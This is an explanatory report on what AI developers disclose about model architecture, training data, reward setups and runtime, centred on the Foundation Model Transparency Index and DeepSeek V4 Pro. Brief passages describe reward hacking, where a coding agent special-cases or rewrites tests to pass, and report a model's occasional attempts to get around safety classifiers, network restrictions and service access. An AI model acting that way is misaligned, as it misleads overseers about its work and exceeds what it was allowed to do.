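# Comparing what AI developers disclose about architecture, training data, rewards and runtime

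## What developers disclose, and in which documents

Companies and institutes that build large AI models usually publish some account of what each model can do, how they tested it and, in varying detail, how they made it. Disclosure is the information a developer gives about a system, either to the public or to a named recipient such as a regulator or an auditor. Disclosure matters most for AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A developer can disclose or withhold four parts of an agent. The architecture is the design and size of the neural network. The training data are the text and other material from which the network learned. The reward setup consists of the tasks, environments, graders and objective that the developer used to train the model by reinforcement learning. The runtime configuration consists of the software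 around the model when the agent runs and the agent's tools, permissions, network access, safeguards and budgets.

Developers vary widely in what they release. The non-profit institute Ai2 released the parameters, data and training code of Olmo 3, which makes it a fully open model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are closed models, which customers use as a service without ever receiving the parameters.

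### From network to working agent

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report that an open-source calendar library gives February the wrong number of days in some leap years. The agent changes two lines of the source code and runs the project's tests, which all pass. How much an outsider can conclude from the passing tests depends on facts about each stage of the agent's development.

The architecture determines how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has and how information flows through it. In the technical report on its V4 series, DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4 Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are used to process any one token (a word or a fragment of one). The most relevant part for the calendar bug is probably attention, the mechanism through which the network draws on earlier text. V4 Pro accepts a million tokens at once,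 enough for a sizeable code base, but it compresses most of them. One kind of attention layer merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one, then uses only the 1,024 most relevant merged entries. Another kind merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries. Both keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. An outsider who knows this, and not just the advertised context length, has reason to ask whether a success on a small library would carry over to a large one, where the faulty line may be half a million tokens back.

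The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts each next token well. V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The outsider wants to know whether that text included the calendar library and the later change in which a volunteer fixed this bug. If the fix was there, the agent may have reproduced it from memory. The share of an evaluation's material that was also in the training data is called train-test overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness with information, and none disclosed this overlap adequately. A cutoff date helps a little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, puts the model's knowledge cutoff at May 2026, so a fix made that June is unlikely to have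 been in the training data.

A pre-trained network continues text, and reinforcement learning trains it to complete tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, describe the method as one that works "without needing an initial definition of 'good' behavior". This makes the method attractive but also vulnerable, because the reward has to stand in for the definition. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, a model can get full marks by treating the dates in the tests as special cases, or by rewriting the tests. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Outsiders therefore need to know what the grader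 checked in training and whether the model could see or alter the tests.

DeepSeek's training has an extra step between the rewards and the finished model. The company first trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each learns from worked examples and then through an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. Test cases and simple rules can grade work that is easy to check. For work that is hard to check, the model being trained grades its own attempts against a rubric, and DeepSeek trains it at the same time to grade better. DeepSeek then trains a single model to match the specialists' outputs and releases that model, so its behaviour when faced with a test suite comes from rewards that the specialists received.

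Deployment turns the model into an agent. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls, checks outputs and decides when to stop. For the calendar bug, it sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it and adds the contents to the context, and this repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the budget runs out. Small choices at this stage change results. DeepSeek moved V4 to a new tool-call format because its experiments showed fewer errors. It also adds an extra instruction at the start of the prompt in the most thorough reasoning mode. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the bare programming interface. On claude.ai, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) includes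 safety rules.

Runtime disclosures also include safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names, with additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test on a security flaw could therefore give different results under the two names. For the leap-year bug, it would be enough to know whether the agent had network access, since the corrected library is on a public server, and how many attempts it made before the reported one.

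### Disclosure, access, openness and explanation

Disclosure is different from access, openness and explanation. Access means being able to test a model. Openness means being able to run it on one's own machines, modify it and pass it on. Explanation means understanding how the model's internal workings produce its output. A developer can offer any of these while disclosing very little, though people often take them as signs of transparency.

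DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test case because it is about as accessible and open as models get. Anyone with enough hardware can download it, place it in their own harness and run the calendar bug a thousand times with the network switched off. DeepSeek also discloses the architecture down to the number of attention heads. It describes the training data as "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories", and adds some general remarks on filtering. Running the model again may produce hints (a patch that matches the volunteer's old one down to the variable names would be suspicious), but it cannot show for certain whether the fix was among the 33 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek isn't unusual among developers of open models. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 points out of 100 for transparency.

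*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) uses "openness" more strictly. It counts documentation of the model and of the data among the components of openness, and requires developers to release that documentation under an open licence. By that standard, a company that releases parameters but does not disclose its data is only partly open. The stricter usage has some merit, but what DeepSeek did is more commonly called "open weights", which does not imply any disclosure about data.

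The same technical report describes two remedies DeepSeek found for sudden jumps in the training error while training V4. One assigns tokens to parts of the network using slightly outdated parameters, and the other keeps certain internal values from growing past 10. DeepSeek describes both in enough detail for another laboratory to copy them, but acknowledges that a comprehensive theoretical understanding of why they work "remains an open question".

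The Claude Opus 5 system card runs to more than 190 pages, but its section on training data and process fills about half a page. According to Anthropic, the data were a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training (everything after pre-training) aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants the model to have. The section does not identify the graders used in post-training. The table of contents lists a three-page review of training data within the alignment assessment. It also lists about five pages of white-box analyses, which examine activity inside the network rather than its answers, but no section on architecture.

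On some questions, however, the card discloses much more than DeepSeek's report. A reader worried that the calendar agent might get around a network restriction to fetch the answer can learn from the card that Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5. It found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. DeepSeek's report has no section on risks or safeguards. Which company is more transparent therefore depends on what one wants to know about.

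### The documents and their origins

None of the established formats covers all four objects by design.

| Format | Year | Designed to cover | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 2018 | Training data | Architecture, reward setup, runtime configuration |
| Model card | 2018 | Basic architecture; training data where feasible | Reward setup, runtime configuration |
| System card, as first conceived | 2022 | How models and other software work together at runtime | Reward setup; details of each model's training data |
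| Reward report | 2022 | Reward setup | Architecture, pre-training data, most of the harness |
| Agent card | 2024 | Runtime configuration | Architecture, training data and rewards of the underlying model |
| Technical report | No fixed origin | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer chooses |

The oldest format in the table, the datasheet, takes its name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Its questions cover why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is good for, and who distributes and maintains it, and they are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to fill in the sheets by hand, because the exercise was supposed to make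 them think. That is feasible for a collection of face photographs, one of the paper's two worked examples, but harder to imagine for 33 trillion tokens. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, a limit that applies to every other format in the table.

Gebru was also among the researchers behind the model card, which followed within months. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked for one or two pages with each released model. They chiefly wanted performance broken down by group, since commercial face recognition had turned out to fail far more often on darker-skinned women. Architecture takes up one line, and both of their sample cards give "Convolutional Neural Net" or something close to it. The format allowed developers to withhold training details from the start. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that training data "may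 not be possible to provide in practice" and that the card should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. One sample card, for a program that detects toxic comments, lists its training data as proprietary and names a few sources. The card has no field for rewards or for a harness, a minor omission in a format tried out on a smile detector. Mitchell and colleagues used "environment" to mean physical conditions such as lighting and humidity.

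The system card began as a response to a criticism of the model card. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that models seldom work alone, and that the same image classifier does one thing in a filter for harmful content and another in a recommender. Its pilot card described how Instagram ranks posts in a feed. OpenAI made a similar argument to NTIA, the United States agency that advises on telecommunications policy, saying that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring. The term "system card" now mostly means a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering evaluations, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models.

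Technical reports have no standard template, so they vary in what they disclose. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) compares several. Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a filtered web crawl and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The researchers behind BLOOMZ, an openly developed language model, documented their specific data sources. NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to compare models, or even to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". When a report includes much more about architecture than about data, a reader cannot tell whether an executive decided on that or whether there was more to write about the architecture.

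Gilbert and colleagues designed the reward report to supplement datasheets and model cards. They argued that the main risks in ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, which people can inspect afterwards, whereas in reinforcement learning they come from how the designers specified the task. Someone therefore has to record the reward choices beforehand and revise the document as the system's behaviour becomes known. They worked through cases in video recommendation, road traffic and power grids, but the argument applies at least as well to a coding agent that learns from test suites.

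Little documentation exists for agents specifically. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) listed twelve documentation frameworks in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found none comparable to the agent cards in that index and its 2024 predecessor. Outside researchers fill in these cards from public information and correspondence with developers, so a card can only be as complete as the developer's disclosures.

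Another kind of document, a form about training data, has appeared in Europe. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), in the name of its Irish subsidiary and separately from the system card. Readers who want to know what Anthropic discloses about the model now have to read the summary, the system card and the latest Risk Report.

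## How disclosures are scored and compared

Finding out which developers disclose most requires reading all these documents for every developer and deciding what should count. A disclosure index does this once and publishes the result as a score. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford has run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) Wan and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025, and it appears to be the latest. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, still treated its results as current in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (13 October 2026).

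### From documents to a score

The index has 100 indicators, each a question with a stated pass criterion, notes on what would satisfy it, and a sample answer that passes. A company gets one point or none for each. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Thirty "model" indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release. The other 36, the "downstream" indicators, cover what happens afterwards, including usage, monitoring and rules for users. Every company earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, but only IBM earned the point for naming the sources of its licensed data.

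In spring 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model, indicator by indicator. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The remaining ten have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Of the companies that did not take part, one said it does not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

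Two members of the team then independently scored every indicator for every company, which made 1,300 pairs of decisions. They disagreed on 138 of them, an agreement rate of 89.4%, and settled those by discussion. That rate is respectable but less impressive than it looks, because two people guessing at random with about the right share of passes would agree a little over half the time. Each company then had a week to respond to its provisional score. The replies corrected or added to disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators per company. They raised the average score by 9.71 points, close to a quarter of the final mean, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19 points.

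The table gives the final totals and the changes since 2024. The changes come from the paper and the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Company | Model scored | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
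| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 | New |
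| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | New |

(The paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with its mean.)

The mean score is 40.69 out of 100. It would be 36 without IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the index's history. OpenAI, in the middle of the ranking, has 35. Companies averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). Upstream scores also vary the most, from zero for Midjourney and Mistral to all 34 points for IBM.

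Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. They argue that copyright lawsuits and competition give every developer a motive to keep quiet about data and computing power, yet some disclose a great deal. This is true but incomplete, because the companies don't all have the same amount to lose. IBM put the total cost of a Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters at $10 million. It sells to businesses, which often want assurances about training data before they buy. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power said the least about it. IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost every question on the list, but it is much weaker evidence of how much OpenAI or Google would lose by answering.

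Some of IBM's lead may also come from filling in the form carefully. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and note that almost every IBM answer follows the sample's format. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues declare these partnerships and say they had no effect on the scores.

A developer can earn a point in the index without disclosing the fact in question. If it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the company that does know. This is fair, since the developer can't publish a number it doesn't have. A developer can also usually earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

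### Did disclosure fall between 2024 and 2025?

The mean score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to about 40, and the drop became the headline. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cited the two averages as evidence that disclosure had declined overall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the research team's own announcement, reports the same fall "with this change in criteria in mind". Exame told its readers to interpret the figure carefully. That caution is warranted because the questions, the companies and the people writing the reports all changed between the two editions.

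Of the 100 indicators in 2025, only nine stayed the same and 55 were new. The team produced the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and deliberately made several of them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for after pre-training. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to disclose only their five largest data sources, and there is a new allowance for information held by someone else. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, so the net effect of the changes is unknown.

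The effect of the change in companies is easier to measure, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the mean score. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, nine of which were scored again in 2025. The published totals suggest that the five that left averaged a little over 60, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. For the nine companies in both years, the mean fell only from about 55 to about 49. The exact 2024 score of AI21 Labs hardly affects this result.

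In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports, but in 2025 only seven did, a drop from 74% to 30% of the companies contacted. Reports by companies averaged 54 points in 2025, and reports by the index team averaged 25. A company can disclose things in its report that it has never published, whereas the team can only search for what is already public. Companies that decline to write a report are probably also more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a company can pass only by having released something publicly, such as a model's parameters or documentation. Companies that wrote reports passed 4.6 of the six on average and the others passed 3.5, a far smaller gap than in the total scores.

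Two returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped writing their own reports. Without them, the mean score of the remaining seven fell by less than two points. Five of those seven lost points, but gains at IBM and Writer almost offset the losses. Companies first filed their own reports in 2024, which probably also inflated the earlier rise in the average score, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on identical questions. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures.

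Individual answers are better evidence of a decline than the averages. Wan and colleagues compared what the same company disclosed on the same point in successive years. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had previously reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. In its GPT-4 documentation, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems find and punish misuse, but its o3 system card offers little more than a remark that the model can refuse certain image requests.

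These comparisons keep the company and the topic constant but not the model, which can matter a good deal. Mistral lost 37 points, the largest fall, partly because the model scored in 2024 had open weights and Medium 3 does not. Mistral may have released a different kind of product rather than become more secretive, but either way it discloses less about its current flagship.

Several large developers disclosed less about their newest flagship models than about earlier ones, but there is no good support for the claim that the industry became 17 points less transparent or that disclosure fell by almost a third.

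Companies used to leave an answer blank when they had nothing to disclose, but they now often write that they are refusing. Anthropic's report gives the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledges non-disclosure for 33 and Google for 30, sometimes with reasons. A refusal and a blank both score zero, but NTIA had complained that readers could not tell concealment from ignorance, and a written refusal at least makes the difference clear.

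### The effect of weighting

Every indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. The acceptable-use policy has five and the architecture has two, one for basic properties and one for a detailed description. The policy therefore counts two and a half times as much as the architecture. This ratio is a side effect of how Wan and colleagues divided up the topics, and they don't claim that the policy is that much more important.

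How much this matters depends on which companies one compares. The paper reports the percentage of indicators each company passed in each of 15 main subdomains. Here are some results for Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepSeek's R1, with averages that weight each subdomain equally.

| Subdomain | Indicators | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 25% | 17% |
| Data properties | 5 | 0% | 20% |
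| Compute | 9 | 0% | 44% |
| Model information | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Average of the four rows above | | 12.5% | 39% |
| Risks | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 57% | 0% |
| Average of the three rows above | | 66% | 13% |
| Average of all 15 subdomains | | 52% | 33% |

The same answers give three different averages. Anthropic is well ahead of DeepSeek overall, and it discloses about five times as much for a reader who is worried about misuse, but DeepSeek discloses about three times as much as Anthropic for a reader who wants to know how the model was built.

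The method of averaging also affects the size of the gap. The average for the first group of four gives the four indicators on model information the same weight as the twelve on data acquisition. If every indicator counts equally, DeepSeek scores 33% (10 of 30) and Anthropic 13% (4 of 30), which is a smaller gap.

Wan and colleagues also calculated the share of the 100 indicators on which each pair of companies got the same score, which shows when such reversals are possible. For Anthropic and DeepSeek the share is 0.52, so they differ on 48 indicators. Since Anthropic's total is 14 points higher, it must have passed 31 indicators that DeepSeek failed and failed 17 that DeepSeek passed. With that many differences in each direction, which company ranks higher depends heavily on which indicators the reader cares about.

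Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score on 85 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic passed 13 and OpenAI only two, which concern its rewards for people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data. Almost any sensible weighting would put Anthropic's Claude 4 disclosures ahead of OpenAI's for o3. Amazon and Google scored 39 and 41, but their disclosures are less alike than those totals suggest. They differ on 18 indicators, of which Google passed ten and Amazon eight. Comparing totals is reliable when one company has disclosed nearly everything the other has, plus more. Otherwise, readers need to compare the individual answers.

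The index has a more serious gap for agents. Twenty of its 100 indicators concern training data, but none of the definitions mentions graders, tool permissions, network access or the number of attempts. Training objectives, the system prompt and agent protocols (the standards by which agents connect to tools and to one another) are each worth one point. The developer of the coding agent that fixed the calendar library could get a very high score without disclosing whether the model had learned from a grader it could fool, or whether the agent could download the corrected file. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues does cover agents at runtime.

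### Openness gradings and safety scorecards

Other rankings of AI developers measure different things, and people often cite them all as measures of transparency.

Openness gradings, such as *The Model Openness Framework*, cover what a developer releases and what others may do with it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate Open Source AI Definition that sets conditions a system must meet to be called open source AI. The European Open Source AI Index compares the openness of generative models component by component.

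These standards can be strict. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases outside that sample do include one, such as Olmo 3. Another example appears in the introduction, where Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing a national model with its data and training code.

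Releasing a model's parameters earns one point in the transparency index. Developers that release them also tend to score higher on the rest, with the five open developers averaging 50 and the eight closed ones 35. IBM accounts for most of this difference, and without it the open developers average 39. Writer came second overall without releasing its model's parameters. An openness grading would put Writer near the bottom and DeepSeek well above it, without contradicting the index.

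Safety scorecards assess how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the latest edition. The evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments.

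The same document can earn a company a high score for disclosure and a low one for safety. One indicator in the transparency index is whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would, for example, decide not to release a model. Seven of the 13 companies did. If one of them raised its thresholds next year and published the new ones just as clearly, it would keep its point, but a safety evaluator would have good reason to lower its grade. Conversely, a laboratory with excellent precautions that it never describes would get no credit for them in a disclosure index. The two kinds of score are still connected, because safety evaluators outside a company have little information beyond what it discloses or agrees to tell them.

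Free Systems' *Model Cards* is one of the more informal comparisons. It turns developers' model cards, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, into trading cards so that people can compare the safety evidence and spot gaps in the reporting. It covers newer models than the 2025 index does, but because it relies on model cards, it will contain little on the topics that developers leave out of them.

### Three grades and five models

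Yes-or-no scoring makes it easier for two scorers to agree, but it discards useful detail. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training a model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUs. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors for a newer model, split roughly 60 to 40 between Nvidia and Google. Both answers earned the point, although the second is vaguer. Meta gave the type of chip but not the number and got no point, the same score as a company that disclosed nothing.

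A comparison of architecture, training data, reward setup and runtime configuration needs at least one grade for cases like Meta's, and three grades in total are enough. A disclosure is *specific* if it has enough detail for an outsider to check or use, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 61 layers. It is *general* if the developer names something without giving details, as when DeepSeek lists "web pages" and "codes" among its training data. The grade is *none found* if a search finds no public statement. A five-point scale could capture finer differences, but two people would often grade the same disclosure differently. The transparency index's scorers disagreed on about one decision in ten even with only two options.

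"None found" is a deliberately modest label. It describes the result of a search, and searches miss things. Wan and colleagues have unusually good evidence on this, because they ran an AI agent built on Claude 4 alongside their own staff for the six companies that wrote no reports. The agent missed relevant information on an average of eight indicators per company. The staff, who are experts in this field and spent weeks on it, missed information on 13. (The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything it found.)

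The agent found information the staff had missed only 0.5 times per company on upstream indicators, against 8.7 times on downstream ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that upstream facts tend to be in a few long documents, where careful reading finds them, while downstream facts are scattered over many pages. If that holds generally, "none found" is fairly reliable for architecture and training data, which a developer would probably disclose in a technical report or system card. It is less reliable for an agent's runtime, because the relevant sentence may be in a help page or a changelog.

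The grade can also go out of date. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Anyone who graded Gemini 2.5 at its release would have recorded "none found" for facts that Google disclosed later.

Each of the four objects gets its own grade, and there is no total score. A total would require deciding how much architecture matters relative to rewards, and that decision can determine which developer ranks higher, as with Anthropic and DeepSeek.

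The comparison covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Olmo 3. The first three are closed models, for which outsiders depend most on what the developer discloses. They come from large American companies whose earlier models all scored in the middle of the index. OpenAI and Anthropic made very similar disclosures in 2025, so including both shows whether they have since diverged. The parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro are public but its training data are not, so including it helps separate what people can learn by examining a model from what only the developer can tell them.

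Olmo 3 is the reference point because, as a fully open model, it shows what a complete account can contain, including the make-up of training data, which a closed developer may not disclose. Its developer, Ai2, has no score in the transparency index, which leaves out non-profit and academic developers. IBM's Granite, with 95 points, would have been the obvious alternative. IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them and gives access to external parties such as auditors, but Olmo 3's data are public, so anyone can check a claim about them without requesting access.

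The five models were chosen deliberately, and the four companies behind them scored between 32 and 46 in 2025. The set therefore includes no high scorer like IBM and no low scorer like xAI or Midjourney. If three of the five models get "none found" on some point, that proportion is a poor estimate for the industry.

The 2025 scores also can't substitute for new grades. They apply to o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral's drop shows how much a score can change from one flagship to the next. Documents about a model's immediate predecessor have a similar limit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is good evidence of what Anthropic usually discloses, but it can't establish what data or rewards Anthropic used to train Opus 5.5.

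## Disclosing the architecture

A complete account of a model's architecture lets an outsider estimate what the model costs to store, run and train, and identify the other models that shaped it. The account covers seven items: the number of parameters (total and active), the design of the layers and their attention, the routing between experts, the context length, the modalities, the parent and teacher models, and the numerical precision of the version customers use. DeepSeek discloses most of these for V4 Pro, which makes it a convenient example.

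### The seven items and their uses

V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 routed experts, which are small sub-networks, and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the routed experts for each token and activates the best six, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule based on the token's identity picks them. All 1.6 trillion parameters have to be in memory, but only the 49 billion active ones are used to process a given token. An outsider who mistakes one number for the other will be wrong about memory or computation by a factor of about 33.

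The design of the layers and their attention determines how much memory long inputs need. In every layer, a model stores entries for the earlier text, which together are called the KV cache. In a common design that DeepSeek uses as its baseline, the cache takes up about 4 kilobytes per token per layer, or 250 gigabytes for a million tokens in 61 layers. DeepSeek claims that V4 needs about 2% of that, and an outsider can check the claim. About 30 of V4 Pro's layers merge every four tokens into one entry of 576 bytes, which comes to 4.3 gigabytes for a million tokens. The index for finding relevant entries adds 0.5 gigabytes, and the more heavily compressed layers add 0.1. The total is about 5 gigabytes, or 2% of 250.

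V4 Pro has a context length of a million tokens, which limits how large a code base can fit in the context. DeepSeek capped the context at 512,000 tokens in its own coding tests.

Modalities are the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images or sound. NVIDIA's documentation for V4 Pro lists text as its only input. An agent built on it can't process a screenshot of a calendar unless a second model describes the picture, and an evaluator would then be testing two models.

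A parent is a model whose parameters the developer used as a starting point. A teacher is a model whose outputs the developer trained the new one to imitate, a method called distillation. V4 Pro has more than ten teachers. Outsiders who know a model's parents and teachers can ask which faults it might have inherited from them, and can add up the cost of training those older models.

Precision is the number of bits that store each parameter. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer bits to save memory. Four bits can represent at most 16 different values. DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro lists four bits for the expert parameters and eight for most others. The base model, which is the version before post-training, mainly uses eight. The transparency index has an indicator for the quantization of the version served to customers, because that version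 may differ from the one the developer tested.

### A worked calculation

Each expert in V4 Pro has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers. The rest follows from these dimensions, together with the number of layers and the amount of training data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 | 66 million parameters |
| All routed experts | 66 million × 384 experts × 61 layers | 1.55 trillion parameters |
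| Memory for the routed experts | 1.55 trillion × half a byte | 0.77 terabytes |
| Expert parameters active per token | 66 million × 7 experts × 61 layers | 28 billion parameters |
| Arithmetic per token in use | 2 × 49 billion | 98 billion operations |
| Arithmetic for pre-training | 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations |

The factor is two because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction, which raises the factor to six. Both factors are standard approximations.

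The routed experts make up about 97% of the model, so their precision almost entirely determines how much memory it needs. At eight bits they would take 1.55 terabytes, so a company hosting the model has a strong financial reason to store them at four bits.

The training figure is best read as a lower bound because it leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself, which grows with the length of the text, the reinforcement learning, the training of the teachers and any abandoned runs. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ operations for its model in 2024, about a sixteenth of this figure. The company disclosed no such figure in 2025.

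### Who discloses architecture

Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index scored zero on model information: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. This subdomain has four indicators. Six companies passed the indicator for basic properties such as size and modalities, five passed the one for a detailed description of the architecture, and seven passed the one for model dependencies, meaning parent and teacher models. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the time and computing power needed to run the model on a specified task and specified hardware.

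Combining these counts with each company's score shows that AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta were the only companies to describe their architecture in detail. They were also the only five to release their models' parameters. Anthropic's single point was for dependencies. Wan and colleagues favour how much each company cares about disclosure as the explanation, but the decision to release parameters explains disclosure of architecture better. Anyone who downloads a model can see the size of its layers, so an open developer gives up little by describing them.

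The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives no parameter count, layer design or precision, and neither does OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the European Union. These are the most likely places for such facts, but a statement elsewhere would change the grades below.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
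|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | None found | Specific |
| Layers and attention | None found | Specific |
| Expert routing | None found | Specific |
| Context length | Specific, but second-hand | Specific |
| Modalities | General | Specific |
| Parents and teachers | Specific on parents, general on teachers | General |
| Precision as served | None found | Specific |
| **Architecture as a whole** | **General** | **Specific** |

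*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent reference page, lists Astra's context length as 1,050,000 tokens and its maximum output as 128,000. OpenAI describes Astra as a text-output model with "multimodal understanding capabilities". It trained the model on more than a million hours of video, but partly in the form of captions, transcripts and metadata, so the training data does not show that Astra can accept video as input.

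OpenAI states that Astra is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data, and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models, which it doesn't name. The overall grade of "general" is generous, because OpenAI discloses almost nothing about the network itself.

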